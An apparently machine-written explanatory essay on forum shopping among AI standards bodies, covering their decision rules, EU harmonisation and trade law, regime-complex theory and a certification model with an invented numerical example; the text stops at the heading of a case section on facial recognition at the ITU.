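# Forum shopping among AI standards bodies and its effect on safety requirements

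## What AI standards bodies do and when their standards bind anyone

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules or characteristics for a product, process or organisation. Standards bodies write and publish these documents by a set procedure, and since the late 2010s many have begun writing them for artificial intelligence. Their AI standards cover subjects including vocabulary, data quality, risk management, security and, most recently, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act for a user, calling tools and exchanging messages with other programs. Most of these standards are voluntary. No authority divides the work among the bodies, and several cover the same subjects.

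Forum shopping among standards bodies means choosing the one that promises the most favourable result. A software company that has drafted an agent protocol, a set of rules for how AI agents exchange messages, can give the draft to an industry foundation, bring it to the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols, or ask its government to take it to a United Nations agency. A company that sells a hiring tool, and whose customers want proof that it manages AI responsibly, can buy an audit against an international management standard, wait for a European one, or follow a national framework. Companies have respectable reasons to prefer one body to another, such as speed, cost and expertise, but they may also hope, less respectably, that one will require less of them. How far forum shopping can lower safety requirements depends on who decides what goes into a standard and what makes anyone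 follow it.

### The bodies and their decision rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. They run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, and ITU-T is its standards arm. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. Europe's three recognised standards organisations are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC are federations of national bodies and work on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21. ETSI grew out of telecommunications. Industry foundations such as the Linux Foundation host specifications and open-source code for the companies that fund them.

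The table's counts of AI standards published or begun by 1 November 2025 come from Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* and cover three of these organisations. The European Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average to develop, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The other durations are rough, since a contested text can take twice as long as an uncontested one.

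| Body | Who may take part | Who decides, and how | Usual time | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | Experts sent by national bodies; 51 participating members, 26 observers | National bodies, one vote each: two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Planned at 18 to 36 months, often longer | 82 standards: vocabulary, risk, management, data, bias |
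| ITU-T | Governments; companies and universities as paying members | Consensus; any government present can block a text with policy or regulatory implications | A year or more of drafting, then about two months for a purely technical text | AI in networks and health; agents |
| IETF | Any individual | "Rough consensus", which working-group chairs judge without counting votes; a steering group then approves | Commonly two years or more | Signals about AI use of web content; proposals on agent communication |
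| W3C | Member organisations and invited experts; anyone in its community groups | Consensus, then review by the members | Several years; community-group reports are quicker | Machine learning in browsers; a community group on agent protocols |
| ETSI | Companies, universities, public bodies and associations, as direct members | Consensus, or a weighted vote of 71%; national bodies vote on full European Standards | One to two years for a specification, longer for a European Standard | 56 standards, mostly on telecoms, networks and cybersecurity |
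| CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | Over 1,000 experts, through national bodies | National bodies, by weighted vote | Six years on average for a European standard | 40 projects, 31 of them meant to support the EU's AI Act |
| National bodies | Varies by country | Varies by country | Varies | National AI standards; votes in ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC |
| Industry foundations | Companies that pay; often anyone who contributes code | Maintainers or a steering committee, under a project charter | Days to months | The agent protocols MCP and A2A |

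The column on decisions matters most to a company that has a draft standard to propose. At ETSI it can join and vote in its own name. At ISO it has to persuade a national delegation, and who leads standards work differs a good deal between countries. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) explains that the American National Standards Institute is an independent non-profit under which industry leads and the government acts mainly as convenor and participant, whereas Chinese ministries lead standards work in the sectors they administer. Each country has one vote, which can therefore represent an industry's view or a ministry's, depending on the country. The IETF does not hold votes, so a large company's advantage is that it can afford to send more engineers for longer.

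The organisations also differ in how much outsiders can see, which affects how easily anyone can detect forum shopping. The IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists, so outsiders can trace a proposal that fails there. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* partly because, for many institutions, no public record shows who proposed a standard or helped draft it, and no public dataset shows who has adopted which one. One interviewee remarked that some people who write standards treat ISO as the tool for every problem, which suggests that those who produce standards have their own incentives. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that favours market-driven standards, similarly complains in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that bodies start new AI projects where a small change to an existing standard would do, and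 that some participants use the projects to advance their own policy or trade interests.

### "Shall" and "should"

Standards separate what a user has to do from what the drafters advise. ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The IETF defined its own terms in 1997 in RFC 2119, and W3C specifications generally use them too. In these terms, "MUST" and "SHALL" mark an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" allows an implementer to depart from the text for a good reason, after weighing the consequences.

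Take the sentence "An agent shall ask the user before it spends money". A product that skips the question does not conform to the standard. Change "shall" to "should" and the same product conforms. Since a safety requirement can disappear by way of one word, the vote on a draft may matter less than a late edit that nobody outside the committee notices. (Neither word has any hold on a company that never claims to conform.)

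Whether a document can bind anyone also depends on its type. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, contains requirements that an auditor can check a company against. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on AI risk management, so an auditor can't pass or fail a company on it. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft at the IETF, but it expires after six months and carries no endorsement, even if it uses the word "MUST".

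The number of "shall" requirements in a standard is a poor measure of how much safety it requires. A management system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes. It might say "The organisation shall assess the risks of its AI systems", but a company can meet that requirement with an assessment that accepts a high risk. A product standard might instead require an agent to halt within a second of a stop command.

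### Interoperability and externalities

Companies adopt some standards eagerly and others only under pressure. The usual explanation goes back to the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who in 2001 sorted standards by the problem they address. Roberts and Ziosi describe the four classes. Technological interconnectivity standards let separately built systems work together, as a common track gauge does for trains. Transactional standards, such as a standard licence, make dealings between organisations easier. Physical externality standards limit harm that one party does to another, such as pollution. Policy externality standards address problems that one jurisdiction's laws cause for people in another.

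For the adoption of safety rules, the main distinction is between standards for interoperability and standards that limit physical harm. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) explains the difference with game theory. Interoperability is a coordination game because each company gains by doing what the others do. Companies may disagree about which standard to adopt, since each may prefer a different one. Once they have settled on one, none of them profits by leaving it, so it needs no enforcement. Limiting harm is more like a prisoner's dilemma. Each company saves money by skipping a safeguard whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would be better off if everyone used it. An outside party therefore has to reward compliance or punish noncompliance.

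The same standard can fit more than one class. Cihon classifies ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, under interoperability because it helps companies contract with one another across a supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi classify it under physical externalities because it prevents harm. Both classifications have some merit, so it probably makes more sense to classify individual provisions than whole standards.

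Roberts and Ziosi saw comparatively little demand for interoperability standards in advanced AI, since models from different companies had little need to work together. Agents that must connect to one another's tools do create that need, and to connect they have to follow a shared protocol's message format. The protocol might also require agents to log their actions or obtain consent before a payment, but an agent can ignore those provisions and still connect unless the designers build in a check, such as having the other side refuse a message that lacks proof of consent. Wide adoption of a protocol is therefore weak evidence that anyone follows its safety provisions.

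### How a text moves between bodies

A company's first choice of venue need not be its last, because the bodies have arrangements for taking over one another's work.

Two agreements allow international and European standards bodies to approve a text at the same time. The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement, whose current form dates from 2016, links the IEC with CENELEC. According to Hennessy and Mügge, a CEN-CENELEC committee can draft a European standard itself, perhaps building on international material, or the European bodies can adopt a finished ISO or IEC standard with or without amendments. About 20 of SC 42's AI standards overlap with the CEN-CENELEC work plan. A text that American, Chinese and Saudi delegates helped to negotiate can thus become a European standard, but it can gain legal effect under the AI Act only if it passes a separate check against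 the Act's requirements.

ISO and IEC also run fast-track procedures for information technology. A national body, or an organisation with qualifying liaison status, can submit an existing standard, which skips the drafting stages and goes to a ballot of national bodies. A related procedure, for "publicly available specifications", lets approved outside consortia do the same. W3C's web accessibility guidelines became an ISO/IEC standard through this second procedure in 2012, as did the Linux Foundation's format for listing software components in 2021.

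A company can therefore settle the content of a specification in a small venue and then have it approved as a standard in a large one. National bodies can still comment or vote no, so the second stage provides some check. But the text is finished by then. If products already use it, adding a safety requirement means breaking working software, and changes become more disruptive the longer the specification has been in use.

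### Routes from voluntary standard to obligation

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard legally binding is for a legislature or regulator to require compliance with it in a rule. In a 2019 search, Cihon found government regulations that mandated ISO standards but none that mandated standards from IEEE, the engineers' association best known for Wi-Fi, although both bodies were then writing AI standards. This difference gives a company that wants a standard to carry legal weight a reason to choose ISO, even where another body would work faster.

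The European Union uses a softer form, the presumption of conformity, under which a company that meets a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission drafts a request for standards and consults stakeholders on it. Member states approve the request, according to the *Policy brief* from Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, and it then goes to the European standardisation organisations as a formal mandate. Technical committees of national delegations and stakeholder representatives write the text, and consultants assess whether it reflects the law. The standard becomes harmonised, and gains its legal effect, if the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may still prove its compliance another way, but it must then persuade a regulator that its method suffices. The Commission finalised its request for AI standards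 in May 2023, covering ten areas that include risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

This arrangement narrows the choice of venue more than any other. ICC notes that the work of ISO, IEEE and other international bodies remains voluntary in Europe unless the European organisations adopt it. As far as Hennessy and Mügge could tell in late 2025, even ETSI had no AI standard designated for harmonisation under the request. If harmonised standards fail to appear or fall short, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications". Kerry thinks this power could undermine consensus standards, and observes that the final text of the AI Act narrowed the grounds for using it. The power is also useful for safety, because participants who water down or stall a requested standard risk the Commission issuing its own text instead.

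Public purchasing can make standards binding without any new law. Cihon reports that EU member states must draw on European or international standards in procurement where these exist. The US Department of Defense puts standards into its requests for proposals and then into contracts, and judges suppliers' performance against them. It also instructs its project managers to tailor one such standard, on the life cycle of engineered systems, by removing criteria that fall outside a project's scope, so a contract may include fewer criteria than the published standard.

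Private contracts can also make a standard binding, as when a large customer requires its suppliers to meet it. Insurers or courts may also treat companies that meet it more favourably. Suppliers usually prove compliance with a certificate. Independent certification companies, rather than ISO or IEC, issue these certificates and charge for the audit. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Cihon reports that the whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility, and adds that the standard clearly did not solve the larger environmental problems.

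AI suppliers may be harder to bind to a standard. Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said adoption of international AI standards is low, except for ISO/IEC 42001, partly because industry consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose. Roberts and Ziosi also doubt that big customers can discipline AI suppliers as a dominant supermarket chain disciplines its own, because buyers of general-purpose models are scattered across every sector. If so, a supplier that dislikes one certificate has a fair chance of finding customers who accept another, or none.

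### World trade rules and the meaning of "international"

Finally, standards can bind governments through trade law. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have applied since 1995, restricts their use of product rules as disguised protection. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis for" it where they exist or are close to completion, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health or safety. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues such an objective and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut that presumption.

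This gives an international standard less leverage in practice than on paper, where a weak standard could pull national rules down with it. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the complaining country must show that the standard would have been effective and appropriate, so a government that wants stricter safety rules does not have to start by proving the standard inadequate. Disputes are also rare. For 2015, Cihon gives figures of about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and six disputes. He also points out that the agreement covers products and their related processes, and that scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital goods. It may not cover a standard for managing an organisation, or for an AI model that customers reach only as an online service. The agreement also does not require governments to regulate.

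The agreement describes an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but does not list the bodies that qualify. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards, which also name no bodies. The principles are transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Coherence means that bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work, which is as close as trade law comes to addressing the overlap among AI standards.

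Roberts and Ziosi call ISO, IEC and ITU the three bodies "formally recognised by the WTO", while Cihon notes that the agreement does not define international standards bodies. The text supports Cihon's reading. The agreement borrows definitions from ISO and IEC and sends standards bodies' notifications through them, but no clause says that only they can set international standards. IEEE declared in 2017 that it follows the principles, but when Cihon wrote in 2019, nobody had tested that claim in a dispute. The United States has long preferred to let any body qualify by its conduct.

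The EU's Regulation 1025/2012 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) reserves the word "standard" for specifications from a recognised standardisation body, and Article 2 lists the international bodies as ISO, IEC and ITU. An IETF protocol can therefore be an international standard in an American trade argument but only a technical specification under EU law. The Commission can still identify specifications from other organisations as fit for public purchasers to cite, and it has done so for IETF and W3C work.

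Parliament and Council have amended the Regulation but not yet replaced it. A 2022 amendment reserved the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standardisation bodies. This chiefly affected ETSI, where companies from outside Europe vote as members. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation, COM(2026) 780, that would repeal the old one (Dutch government note, *Fiche*, 1848.nl, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, attributes the revision partly to the system's poor fit with software and other fast-moving technology.

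The proposal would let the Commission address standardisation requests to bodies it designates beyond the three European organisations. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, describes this change as perhaps the most important in the text. More venues could then lead to a presumption of conformity, although the Commission would choose among them, rather than the company with a draft. EUbusiness reports that the proposal also sets conditions and safeguards on the use of outside specifications, provides for interim documents that could support conformity before a full standard is ready, and sets a target of four years instead of six. The bodies would also have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, which would make forum shopping much easier to study.

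None of this is law yet. Parliament and Council still have to examine the proposal, and the 2012 list remains in force until they agree on a text. On 3 December 2026, small-business associations were still asking for stronger representation in the proposal, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

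## What theory predicts when institutions overlap

Political scientists were studying overlapping institutions in trade, patents and the environment long before most AI standards existed. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced their term for such an arrangement, a regime complex. A regime is a set of rules and procedures that governments have agreed for one subject, usually with an organisation to run it. In a regime complex, several regimes cover the same subject and none ranks above the others, so a decision in one does not extend to the others or override them. Economists studied forum shopping separately, asking which standards body the owner of a technology would choose and why it would ever choose a strict one.

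### Plant genes under five sets of rules

Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of plant genes. For centuries nobody owned them, and anyone could take a seed or a cutting. Then biotechnology made the genes look valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on the varieties they had improved, while developing countries rich in wild plants wanted a share of the proceeds. Five regimes had some authority over the question: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an international network of crop gene banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (known as TRIPS), and the UN Convention on Biological Diversity.

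Developing countries and the United States each took their demands over plant genetic resources to the forum where they were strong. Developing countries dominated the FAO, where in 1983 they obtained a declaration that all plant genetic resources, including commercially bred varieties, were the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks that created the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger patents. Developing countries then added their claims for benefit-sharing to the biodiversity convention. Broadly the same states belong to that convention and to the WTO, yet the two sets of rules diverged, partly because environment ministries attended one negotiation and trade and finance ministries attended the other. A country's position on AI could vary between bodies for the same reason, since its standards institute represents it at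 ISO and its government represents it at the ITU.

Some of these conflicts were deliberate. Governments sometimes write a rule in one regime that is incompatible with a rule in another in order to force a change, which Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. One of their examples is the FAO declaration of 1983. Governments reinterpreted it in 1989 and 1991, and nearly two decades after adopting it they negotiated a new treaty. That treaty set up a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Anyone may draw on the pool, but those who sell products bred from it pay part of their profits into a common fund. The developing countries gained something from the treaty, but not what they had first asked for.

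More often, negotiators tried to avoid a clash. They added "savings clauses", which state that a new treaty leaves an older one untouched, or chose words broad enough for everybody to sign. TRIPS, for instance, lets a country protect plant varieties with patents or with some other "effective" system of its own, and negotiators left the details to a later review. The meaning of such rules then depends on how governments and companies apply them. Such vague wording may be a bigger worry for safety requirements than open contradiction. If two AI standards both require "appropriate human oversight", a company could meet one with a person who approves every payment and the other with a person who reads a monthly report.

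### Who gains from a choice of venue

Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, distinguish two ways governments can use overlapping institutions. The first is forum shopping, in which a government chooses the institution it expects to decide in its favour. Judith Kelley, a contributor to the same set of essays, analysed governments that picked the election monitors they expected to be most lenient, a choice similar to a company's choice of auditor. The second is regime shifting, an idea they take from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in which governments work through another institution to change the rules. Developing countries that had lost the argument over drug patents at the WTO encouraged the World Health Organization, among others, to take a position on patents and public health. They then used those statements to negotiate for exceptions at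 the WTO.

In standards work, a company is forum shopping when it takes its protocol to a foundation because the foundation will approve it quickly. A government would be regime shifting if it obtained a text on AI agents at the ITU to cite against an IETF design. That can matter for safety even if nobody implements the ITU text.

A party may also choose a forum for reasons other than leniency. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) studies complaints between countries that belong to both the WTO and a regional trade agreement. The complaining country can file in either place or not at all. Busch argues that it considers where a ruling would be useful later, as well as where it would win, because other members can use a precedent against the country that obtained it. By analogy, a company might accept a demanding committee at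 ISO to gain the legal weight of an ISO standard, or avoid ISO because of that weight. A careful choice of venue is therefore not enough to show that a company wanted weaker rules.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that success at forum shopping depends on power. The United States has led most of the successful attempts. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to deal with intellectual property, rich countries overrode their protests and moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Daniel Drezner, in the essay that closes Alter and Meunier's collection, argues that overlap generally favours the powerful. The collection as a whole is more mixed, and Alter and Meunier report that weaker states and campaign groups sometimes gain from overlap too.

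The argument from power looks fairly strong for technical standards because taking part is expensive. A large AI company can follow every committee, while a consumer group with one AI specialist can follow only one and has to guess which one will matter.

Governments that dislike the existing institutions can also build their own. Political scientists call this competitive regime creation, a term from Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the organisation that China proposed in July 2025. Companies can do something similar with an industry foundation, at much lower cost.

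### AI as a regime complex

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI governance as a regime complex with no core institution. It cites a Council of Europe inventory of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, 154 by national authorities and 166 by international organisations. The fullest mapping since then is by Geith and colleagues (2025), who coded more than a hundred institutions. As Guey and colleagues summarise it, the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and specialise only weakly by function.

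Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt focused on two properties, hierarchy and division of labour, when they compared regime complexes in 2023. Either one ought to restrain forum shopping. If one body outranked the rest, its standards would prevail over conflicting ones from weaker bodies. If each body had a subject to itself, a sponsor would have no other body to take a proposal to. AI governance appears to have little of either property. The European Union is a partial exception, because the Commission decides which standards count under the AI Act.

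Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI governance instruments by who may join and by how much weight the founding text gives to rights and safety as against sovereignty, development and openness. Those that admit only states with shared values leaned towards rights and safety, while those open to every state gave more weight to sovereignty and development. This is thin evidence that a safety requirement will do worse in an open body such as the ITU. All fifteen cases are treaties, laws, declarations, strategies or government networks and forums, none of which can approve a technical standard. Guey and colleagues did not code the ITU, but they place it near the middle. Their scores also measure emphasis, so a declaration that mentions safety throughout can score as high on safety as a binding law.

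### What would count against the predictions

Almost any history of overlapping institutions contains some conflict and some delay, so researchers can easily find confirmation for whatever they expect. The predictions of strategic inconsistency, lock-in and fragmentation are useful only if it is clear what would refute them.

Strategic inconsistency requires intent. If it occurs in AI standards, a government or company that has lost in one body, or expects to, will sponsor a conflicting rule in another and later cite that rule to press for change in the first. Each step should appear in committee records, at least at the bodies that publish them. The explanation does not apply where two working groups contradicted each other because neither had read the other's draft, and such cases are probably common. It also seems doubtful where the sponsor added a clause that defers to the older text.

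Lock-in means that an early choice persists because switching has become hard. Cihon and colleagues trace an example through environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took its targets and timetables from an earlier convention on air pollution, the Kyoto Protocol copied them from Montreal, and most countries still frame their pledges under the Paris Agreement that way. For AI, lock-in predicts that a safety provision missing from the first widely adopted text will stay missing, even after a better text exists. Counterexamples would be a protocol whose maintainers add a strict requirement after wide adoption and whose users accept it, or users who leave for a stricter rival. A standard's survival is weak evidence of lock-in, because it may last only because nothing better exists. Software fits the theory less easily than treaties do, because maintainers can issue a new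 version in months while a treaty takes years to amend.

Fragmentation means that rules on one subject differ, conflict or leave gaps. Such conflicts can last for decades. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, which other treaties were meant to limit, but from 1987 governments encouraged their use under the Montreal Protocol to replace substances that destroy ozone. Governments resolved the contradiction only with the Kigali Amendment, nearly three decades later. Yet fragmentation can also resolve itself, as when many kinds of trade agreements eventually combined into the WTO, though that took decades too.

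Alter and Meunier link the two outcomes to whether governments want similar things. Governments that do will clear up the ambiguity between overlapping rules, while those that disagree will block clarification and each pick the reading they like. The pessimistic prediction about AI standards is therefore wrong if bodies whose members disagree still align their requirements voluntarily. Agreements such as the one between ISO and CEN show that some coordination already exists, mostly among organisations with overlapping members and similar aims.

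Cihon and colleagues are wary of replacing overlapping bodies with a single AI institution. It would concentrate authority, but if governments designed it badly, it could block better efforts for years, an outcome the researchers call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

### Why a sponsor might choose a strict venue

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) suggests why a company with a free choice might not go to the most lenient body. It starts from the observation that approval is useful only if people believe it, so approval from a body that approves everything would persuade nobody.

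Their model is a three-stage game. The sponsor of a technology picks a certifier, which may be a standards body. The certifier examines the technology, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the sponsor's interests relative to the users', and everyone knows each certifier's weighting.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set this out in symbols. A user's benefit from the technology is

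U = a + b + c

where a is the known appeal of the proposal, b is its hidden quality, and c is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users, such as a promise to license its patents cheaply. At the start neither the sponsor nor the users know b. The sponsor's profit, π(c), falls as the concessions grow.

The standards body learns b. It endorses the technology if

a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

where α is the weight it puts on the sponsor's profit. A body with α at zero endorses only what benefits users. As α rises, so does the number of endorsed technologies that users would be better off without. Users cannot tell which those are, but they can work out the average quality of what a given body endorses. They adopt if a + c plus that average comes to at least zero.

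The sponsor wants the highest chance of adoption with the fewest concessions. A body friendlier to the sponsor is more likely to approve, but users trust its approval less. If bodies exist at every degree of friendliness, the sponsor chooses the friendliest one that users still find credible. It can also use a friendlier body if it concedes more to users, since concessions make up for doubtful quality. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) states the underlying threshold: in a one-off decision, a body can certify effectively only if it gives users' interests enough weight.

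In the model, the sponsor of a proposal with little apparent appeal needs a credible endorsement, so it goes to a demanding body and concedes a lot. The sponsor of an attractive proposal can go to a friendly body and concede little. By this logic, a company whose agent protocol everybody already wants to use has very little reason to submit it to a tough committee.

Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the private choice of certifier when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the standard is very attractive. But the model, as Chiao and colleagues present it, includes only a sponsor, a standards body and users. It leaves out people who never chose the technology but may suffer from it, and much of AI safety concerns them.

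### An illustration with outsiders added

This example uses invented numbers to show what changes when losses to outsiders are included. Suppose 40% of proposed technologies are good and the rest are bad. Users gain 10 from a good one and lose 10 from a bad one, and they can't tell them apart before adopting. Sponsors earn money whenever users adopt. Outsiders lose 8 from each bad technology that users adopt. Three venues are available, and all of them pass every good technology.

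| Venue | Bad technologies passed | Proposals approved | Users' average result per approved technology | Users' total per proposal submitted | Outsiders' loss per proposal submitted | Users and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | −2, so nobody adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 60% | 76% | about +0.5 | +0.40 | 2.88 | −2.48 |
| Strict | 20% | 52% | about +5.4 | +2.80 | 0.96 | +1.84 |

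Of 100 proposals, the middle venue passes the 40 good ones and 36 of the 60 bad ones. Users gain 400 from the good technologies and lose 360 from the bad ones, a net gain of 40 across 76 technologies, or about 0.5 each. This gain is small but positive, so users adopt. The strict venue passes the same 40 good technologies but only 12 bad ones, which makes each approval worth about ten times as much to users. The sponsor still prefers the middle venue, because its chance of approval there is 76% rather than 52%.

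Now count the outsiders. The 36 bad technologies cost them 288, against a gain to users of 40, so the result per proposal is a loss of 2.48. At the strict venue it would have been a gain of 1.84. (These totals leave out the sponsor's profit, which would have to be large to reverse the ranking.)

With these numbers, users will trust any venue that passes up to two thirds of the bad technologies, but users and outsiders taken together start to lose when it passes about 37% of them. Between those two figures, it is sensible for users to trust the venue, but their adoption does more harm than good when the harm to outsiders is included.

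A concession can make matters worse. If the sponsor went to the venue that passes everything and offered each user a free licence worth slightly more than 2, users would adopt all 100 technologies because the licence would compensate them for the bad ones. Outsiders would get no licence and would lose 480, or 4.8 per proposal.

If adopters bore the harm themselves, the sponsor would have to go to the strict venue. Suppose the law made adopters pay the 8 that each bad technology costs outsiders. A bad technology would then cost them 18, and they would reject anything from the middle venue. The same holds for a flaw that mainly hurts the companies that install the product, such as a security hole that lets attackers steal their data. Competition between venues should therefore erode protections for third parties sooner than it erodes protections for customers.

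The example favors the strict venue by assuming that it never rejects a good technology. If it rejected half of the good technologies, its total would fall from +1.84 to −0.16. That is still better than the middle venue's total, but companies' complaints about a slow, over-cautious committee may be justified.

### The evidence from standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They gave each body a point for each of four traits that they took as signs of friendliness to sponsors: being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by majority vote, and being founded after 1995. They admit that simply adding up the points is crude. They then recorded whether each body's rules in October 2002 required sponsors to license their patents free of charge or on "reasonable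 and non-discriminatory" terms, and whether the rules required sponsors to accept binding settlement of disputes.

The friendlier bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness scale, and the others averaged 1.6. Bodies with binding dispute settlement averaged 0.4, and those without it 1.6. Only about 9% of the bodies had either rule, so each comparison relies on few cases. Among bodies that now work on AI, W3C required free licences, while ISO, ITU-T, CEN, IEEE and the IETF asked for reasonable terms. When Chiao and colleagues separated the four traits, two were reliably associated with weak demands: being a special interest group and having only corporate members. Some of the industry foundations that host AI specifications today have both traits to some degree.

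The other main prediction was that attractive technologies go to friendlier bodies. Chiao and colleagues used the maturity of a technical field as a stand-in for attractiveness, and found that bodies in more mature fields scored higher on friendliness. This evidence is weaker because they compared bodies and fields at one moment, without following any sponsor as it chose between venues, and a mature field may have friendly bodies for other reasons. The model also does not cover a sponsor who is turned down and applies again, which Chiao and colleagues list as an open problem.

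The number of venues also matters. When there are only a few, the usual link between friendliness to sponsors and weak demands can reverse. A body known for siding with sponsors has to demand more for its endorsements to be believed, while a body with a strict reputation may ask for less to avoid losing attractive proposals. In the data, friendliness and weak demands were more closely associated in fields with many rival bodies. The average body had about 14 others in its field. A company proposing an AI management standard has far fewer realistic choices, so the company-friendly venue may not be the one that asks for least. Agent protocols are different because a company can set up a new foundation if it dislikes the existing ones.

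The larger difficulty in applying the study to safety is that it measures whether sponsors license their patents cheaply, which is a concession to users. Sponsors sometimes offer this unprompted because they need users' approval. A requirement that an agent identify itself to strangers, for example, burdens the sponsor and gives users little. The study makes it plausible that bodies dominated by sponsors generally require less of them, but it contains no direct evidence about safety requirements.

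### When rivalry raises the rules

Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping can help governance as well as hurt it. The best example of it helping is the ban on landmines. Campaigners and sympathetic governments could not get a ban through the established forum on conventional weapons, so they negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it. Activists later threatened to do the same for autonomous weapons when talks in that forum were going slowly. In both cases, the people seeking another forum wanted a stricter rule. However, a stricter forum may attract fewer members, and those that stay out can be the ones whose conduct matters most.

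Having several venues also makes it possible to try different rules and compare the results. Several venues may also be harder to capture because a lobbyist has to win in more than one, although Cihon and colleagues point out that a powerful company has the resources to do so. There is already some sign that AI firms attend selectively. Leading firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not appear to give the UN's Internet Governance Forum the same priority. This shows that they favor some venues over others, but it is little evidence that they want weak rules.

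The invented numbers can show both effects. If the only venue is the one that approves everything, nobody trusts it, so nobody adopts its standards and the total is zero. Adding the strict venue raises the total to +1.84 because sponsors have to use it. Adding the middle venue as well lowers the total to −2.48 because sponsors move there. A new venue can therefore raise or lower the total, depending on how strict it is compared with the existing venues and on whose trust the sponsor needs. Large public buyers who care about outsiders may refuse a standard approved by the middle venue, while developers who want a working protocol quickly will accept it.

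Theory alone therefore cannot settle this argument. The answer in each case depends on who needed whose approval and what the available texts required.

### Four questions for every case

Overlap among standards bodies lowers safety only if a sponsor's choice of body leads to a weaker requirement and someone then relies on it.

1. Who chose the venue, and why? The best evidence is a defeat in one body followed by an approach to another, or a sponsor's own explanation from the time. Motive is hard to prove, since a respectable reason such as speed can coincide with a wish for weaker rules, and outsiders suffer the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

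2. Was a stricter venue available? It has to have been open to that particular sponsor, competent in the subject, and able to finish while the text was still useful. A body that would have taken six years over a protocol that companies needed in six months was hardly an alternative.

3. Did the chosen text demand less? The comparison should cover the same hazard in both texts and look at what is mandatory. Where the stricter body never produced a text, its earlier drafts or the proposals that the chosen body turned down can stand in for one.

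4. Did the difference bind anyone? A law, a contract, a purchasing rule or a technical check built into the protocol can each make a requirement bite. If companies were free to ignore both texts, the weaker one has cost nobody any protection so far, although it may do so later if a regulator adopts it or if products come to depend on it.

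## Facial recognition and New IP: proposals taken to the ITU before 2021

Critics accused Chinese companies of forum shopping at the ITU well before standards bodies took up AI agents. The accusations concerned two proposals, one on facial recognition in surveillance cameras and the other to redesign the internet's basic protocol. The records show how the choice of standards body was contested but contain little evidence of motive. Because neither proposal became a standard, these cases cannot show what happens when a weak text takes effect.

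### The facial-recognition draft

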